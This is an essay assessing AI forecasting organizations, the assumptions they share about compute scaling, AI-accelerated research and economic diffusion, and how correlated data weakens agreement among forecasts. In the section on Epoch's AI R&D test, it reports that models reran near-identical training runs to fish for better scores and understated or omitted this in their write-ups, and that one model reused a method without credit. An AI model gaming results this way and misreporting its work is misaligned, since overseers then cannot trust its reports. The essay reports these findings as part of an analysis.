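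The total is a rough estimate. It included millions of dollars for the Swift Centre, which replied that it had never received that much and earned most of its income from clients. Abramovitch accepted the correction. The order of magnitude is still plausible, since a reader put the Forecasting Fund's grants at $15.9 million in 2025, a rate that would reach $100 million in a little over six years. Much of the money went to platforms and tools for general forecasting, so the criticism applies less to groups that study AI, such as Epoch, which the essay does not mention.

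Rosenberg replied that much of FRI's influence is confidential. He said FRI had informed AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards as their models improve, advised senior US national security officials, and given presentations to the Congressional Budget Office and other agencies. He argued that FRI should be compared with think tanks and data publishers such as Epoch, whose benefits are also spread widely and hard to measure.

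The secrecy is believable, because companies and security agencies rarely publish the advice they receive. But outsiders can give such claims only limited weight, because they can't see the advice or what the client did with it, and a group is likely to remember the meetings that went well. The Swift Centre's reply has the same problem. The group said it was advising a UK minister's team on a central piece of policy, but didn't name the minister or the policy.

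The comparison with think tanks is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether forecasting is worth funding. Rosenberg was also disappointed by most attempts to measure think tanks' impact, so forecasting could have as much impact as they do and still be a poor use of money. Abramovitch's own examples include AI legislation, which a think tank might also claim as a result. By that standard, the Commission's statement about its guidelines is some evidence for work like Epoch's, while FRI has no equally public evidence.

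Rosenberg conceded a more serious problem when he said he had been "underwhelmed by the accuracy" of typical experts and superforecasters on AI progress. If their forecasts underestimate the pace of progress, a government that plans around them would prepare too late. Rosenberg answered that documenting such errors is useful because officials already rely on economists and other experts and need to know how far to trust them. FRI also plans to identify the forecasters who have been most accurate about AI.

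In the LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, the organizer of a yearly AI forecasting survey noted that people who expected advanced AI before 2030 had so far scored about the same as people who expected it later. The organizer warned against reading much into individual rankings, because they were based on few questions, and found the survey's impact unclear.

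A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge partly agreed with both sides. The grantmaker argued that no important institution would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one, so paying for more precision was probably a waste. In the grantmaker's view, forecasting helped by making an institution write clear questions and state its disagreements openly. The argument about precision applies better to many everyday forecasts than to AI risk, where skilled groups' estimates differ by a factor of ten and a client first has to decide which group to believe.

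A randomized trial could provide better evidence of how forecasts affect decisions. An economist who replied to Abramovitch's essay was planning one that would compare people who receive forecasts with similar people who don't. A cheaper method would be for clients to write down what they intend to do before they see a forecast, then publish both the plan and the final decision once secrecy no longer matters. FRI could ask for this in its contracts, and funders could ask for it in their own grantmaking.

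## Assumptions the forecasting groups share

Comparing several forecasts won't show a government or funder a mistake that all the forecasters made. Four assumptions are common enough in AI forecasting for this to matter. Few groups hold all four, and the AI Futures Project comes closest.

### More compute produces more capability

Epoch AI, Open Philanthropy's researchers and the AI Futures Project all forecast capability partly from compute. Epoch AI says "a core feature" of its view of AI is that exponentially larger investments can lead to large advances in performance. FRI and Samotsvety don't build this assumption into their methods, though their forecasters can use it.

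The best defense of the assumption that performance improves with training compute is that this relationship has held while compute grew by many powers of ten. Larger models also do better than smaller ones in the same family. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) used the relationship to test whether AI was still developing like earlier technologies, and judged that simple scaling rules still predicted performance reasonably well.

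But capability rises only with the logarithm of compute. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, if algorithms did not improve, gaining ten points on Epoch's index would take about 12 times as much compute, and gaining thirty would take about 1,700 times as much. A forecaster therefore also has to assume that developers can keep multiplying their compute or that algorithms will keep improving.

The historical data don't clearly show how much compute alone contributed to AI progress, because developers hired more researchers and collected more data while they were buying chips. They also used many of the chips for experiments that improved their algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes for a rough calculation that experiment compute and labor matter about equally in finding better algorithms. In that case, halving the compute for experiments would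 slow the search by about 29%. A chip shortage would then slow progress through both smaller training runs and slower research.

Capability has risen faster than compute-based forecasts implied, so critics who expected scaling to stop working have been wrong so far. But compute explains less of the latest progress. METR guesses that AI's help with research caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which someone tracking only compute would have missed.

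### Progress leads to a threshold worth dating

AI Impacts, FRI, Samotsvety and Open Philanthropy have all tried to predict when AGI or something like it will arrive, and the AI Futures Project predicts dates for a series of milestones. Epoch mostly publishes continuous measures, but its index also puts every ability on one scale. Jack Clark of Anthropic built a talk around the index, describing it as a graph that "tries to represent all of AI progress".

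Planners need dates, and a single scale of capability is a reasonable simplification if a model that is better at one kind of task is usually better at others. Benchmark scores mostly follow this pattern. But the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that "there is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts" ("AGI is not a milestone", May 2025).

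Recent tests of real work support part of the objection. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A high rank on the general scale evidently does not guarantee that a model can do a particular office job.

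The definition of the threshold can also leave out most of what a planner wants to know. FRI's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last occupation AI masters. If AI passed nine occupations out of ten in 2028 and the last in 2045, AGI would arrive in 2045, even though most of the affected workers would have had a capable competitor for 17 years.

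Narrower milestones avoid some of this. A forecast date is useful to the extent that reaching the milestone has specific consequences. The AI Futures Project's automated coder milestone matters because an automated coder would speed up AI research, and a company could notice when it had one.

### AI can speed up AI research

The AI Futures Project's model and Davidson's takeoff report both rely on AI speeding up its own development. Epoch's trend lines don't explicitly include this feedback, and FRI asks its panels how likely it is.

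Programming takes up much of an AI researcher's day. Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 455* that AI can now automate a major part of AI research because it writes code and increasingly tests and checks it. Clark relies heavily on METR's time horizons, which rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

Research also involves deciding what to try, which METR's tasks mostly don't measure. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most evaluations use only narrow tasks with easily checked results. In each of its two case studies, AI agents received the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and the paper's authors graded the answer. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

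Epoch ran a more precise test in October 2026. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how it worked:

1. Epoch chose a recent training method invented by people, called SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.
2. It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 chip-hours each and no internet access.
3. It asked each to invent a new training method that would beat a strong existing one.
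4. It compared the improvement with SDPO's.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At similar running times, it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also overstated what they had done. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol didn't mention them. If people have to check every result for this, AI saves them less time.

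Coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still fell short of its results. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without giving it credit. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad experiments.

The test is limited to a single invention, which Epoch could choose only because it had worked. Most human researchers would probably also do badly if given one attempt to match a recent success, since many of their ideas fail and never become papers. Epoch also reported that progress had been "exceptionally fast" and that recent models scored far better than models from a year earlier would have.

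Other evidence from the same months looks much more favorable to automation. Build Fast with AI's *AI News Today August 24 2026* (2026) reported on a contest to train a small language model in fewer steps, in which Fable 5 had closed 82% of the gap between a starting point and a human record that dozens of people had built over months. A single run used at most eight chips for eight days (1,536 chip-hours), so a lack of compute probably doesn't explain why the same model did so badly on Epoch's test. A likelier reason is that the contest rewards many small improvements to one number, while Epoch's test required a new idea.

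METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested people working with AI. Participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup between models released about four months apart. This was a small pilot on one easily checked task.

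AI companies report more. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a fairly vague prompt and had it carry out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, but that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help.

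These results are more compatible than they seem, because AI can speed up research a lot without being able to do it alone. If AI did nine tenths of a researcher's work almost instantly and the researcher did the rest at normal speed, the job would go about ten times as fast. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers may need a speedup of roughly that size to explain the company's doubled pace, and staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. The same AI could still fail Epoch's test every time if the tenth it couldn't do was choosing what to try.

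Evidence up to late 2026 therefore supports the first half of the assumption, that AI speeds up AI research, much more strongly than the second, that AI will soon do the research by itself. The research skills that AI still lacks may be the hardest to train. Newsroom America noted that reinforcement learning is difficult to apply where success takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

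### Capable AI quickly changes the economy

The AI Futures Project's scenarios and the default settings of Epoch's GATE model assume that the economy changes soon after AI becomes capable. Most banks don't assume this, and neither did the economists FRI surveyed.

A machine that could do a remote worker's entire job might be easier for existing companies to adopt than electric motors were for factories, and it could help with any reorganization required. Employers would have an incentive to adopt it because they spend a huge amount on wages. AI is also getting better at doing whole paid projects. Human Progress' *A significant increase in digital labor automation* reported that the share of remote freelance projects on which AI's work was judged at least as good as a professional's had risen from 2.5% to 16.1% in under eight months.

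Narayanan and Kapoor gave the best-known criticism in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which were transformative but spread through society over decades. They separate three stages:

- Invention, in which researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation, in which companies turn the methods into products, such as a code editor with built-in AI.
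- Diffusion, in which people adopt the products and reorganize their work around them.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that each stage moves at its own pace, and that adoption in high-stakes fields can trail capability by decades because institutions and regulators slow it down. Benchmarks measure only capability, the first stage. A model's passing score on a law exam is little evidence of whether a law firm can use it safely or would save money by doing so.

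*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that the essay has stayed popular mainly because people want it to be true. That might explain its popularity, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong. A better reply is that sufficiently capable AI would itself remove the obstacles to adoption, by designing the products, training the staff and running new companies that compete with slow ones. Narayanan and Kapoor can't refute this with the history of electricity, because electricity couldn't do any of those things.

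They partly accept the point. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example from AI improving itself, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called advanced AI transformative and announced a nonprofit to study the prospects for self-improvement and the obstacles to adoption. They still expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit the pace.

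The two views are hard to test against each other. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, acknowledged that their view can seem "almost tautological" and said that opposing worldviews can each look that way to the people who hold them. Makrehchi's more usable test is whether labor markets, schools and laws adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months.

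So far, ordinary businesses have adopted AI slowly, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But AI companies are an exception. Anthropic, for example, can use a new model in its own research without waiting for customers or regulators. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore only weak evidence against rapid self-improvement. It is also weak evidence that misuse is unlikely, because an attacker can use AI even if most businesses don't.

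### Why five forecasts can count as one

Groups that share assumptions often share data too. Epoch's capability index shows how far one measurement can travel:

1. Epoch combines scores from more than 40 benchmarks into the index.
2. The AI Futures Project takes the rate of software progress in its timelines model from the index.
3. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes unreleased models.
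4. METR used Anthropic's version to estimate that the company's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).
5. The AI Futures Project used METR's conclusion to revise its dates in November.

Epoch's method thus entered the November forecast by two routes. If developers had recently tuned their models to the kinds of benchmark both indexes use, both indexes would rise too fast, METR's estimate of the acceleration would be too high, and the AI Futures Project's dates would be too early. These results would still agree with one another, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the error. The evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report might reveal it, but outsiders can't check that evidence.

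METR's time horizons are a partial check, since METR measures how long tasks take people instead of combining benchmark scores. But Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the horizons correlate fairly well with Anthropic's index, which would make sense if both depend heavily on programming tasks. In that case, a model that was unusually good at programming would look generally capable on both measures.

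Several forecasts provide less evidence when they share a dataset. Suppose five groups use the same dataset to forecast the year of some milestone. Errors in the dataset typically shift a forecast by 4 years, and errors in each group's own method shift it by another 3, for a combined typical error of √(4² + 3²), or 5 years. If the five forecasts were independent, averaging them would reduce this error to 5/√5, or 2.2 years. Because they share a dataset, averaging reduces only the groups' own errors, from 3 years to 1.3, and the average still has a typical error of about 4.2 years.

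In general, if *r* is the share of the squared error that comes from the common source, *n* forecasts are worth:

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasts

In the example, *r* is 16/25, or 0.64.

| Share of squared error from the common source | Worth of 5 forecasts | Worth of 100 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.64 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Nobody has measured *r*, the correlation between the errors of AI forecasts. Even if it were only 0.25, a hundred forecasts would be as informative as fewer than four independent ones. A decision-maker would usually learn more from one new forecast based on different data than from many more based on the same data.

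The forecasters also know one another from outside Epoch's board. In her November post, Cotra thanks the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for help with modeling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automating AI research, also names Greenblatt, along with Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and Peter Wildeford, whose question prompted Samotsvety's 2022 forecasts. Several groups also depend on the same funder.

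The forecasters' ties to one another probably make each forecast better, because comments from colleagues catch mistakes. They also make the forecasts more alike, because people who discuss the same arguments every week tend to worry about and overlook the same things.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Forecasts from the close community worried about AI have more often underestimated AI capabilities than exaggerated them, though outsiders may expect the reverse. Superforecasters have been especially cautious in predicting progress, as FRI's 2022 tournament showed.

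Specialists have been surprised too. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's estimate of 1.9 times implies that Anthropic made 90% more progress than it would have at the old pace, compared with 30% more at the top of Greenblatt's range.

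The error may be smaller than that, because METR's estimate depends on its analysis choices. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative choices, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The 1.4 figure is only just above Greenblatt's range. Anthropic's models may have improved unusually quickly, or its older models may have scored below their actual ability.

In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, another forecaster admitted to having "completely failed to anticipate" the jump to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, despite already assuming an aggressive trend in which time horizons doubled every three months. Reading from a graph, the forecaster estimated that the score on Anthropic's index had risen by about 8 points in two months, a gain that had previously taken about six months.

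The caution that wins forecasting tournaments is also a shared assumption, and it may be partly to blame for forecasters' errors about AI. It leads nearly all of them to err in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts doesn't remove the error. A government that relied only on superforecasters would have been no safer from shared error than one that relied only on the AI Futures Project.

Cautious forecasting has worked better for AI's effects on the rest of the economy. Banks have ignored the growth that GATE's default settings produce for 2027, and so far nothing has shown them to be wrong.

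### Disagreement among the groups

The groups share data and friendships but still disagree. In October, Owen and Bye concluded that AI was "far from automating AI R&D". A month later, everyone on the AI Futures Project's forecasting team expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Both could be right if progress is fast enough, but they give a policymaker very different impressions.

Epoch's staff have also disagreed among themselves. In a 2025 essay for Epoch, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil argued that fully automating remote work would probably take decades. He and Matthew Barnett also argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy, not from automating research. On that view, an AI company that automated its own laboratory would not quickly transform the economy. Epoch also released GATE, with its forecasts of explosive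 growth, in 2025. Erdil and Barnett were not skeptical of automation itself, since both helped found Mechanize.

According to Toner and colleagues, some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The workshop on automating AI research included both groups.

This disagreement is good evidence that neither the funder nor the community imposes a single view. It is weaker evidence that the underlying measurements are right, because both sides mostly use numbers from Epoch and METR and argue about how to interpret them.
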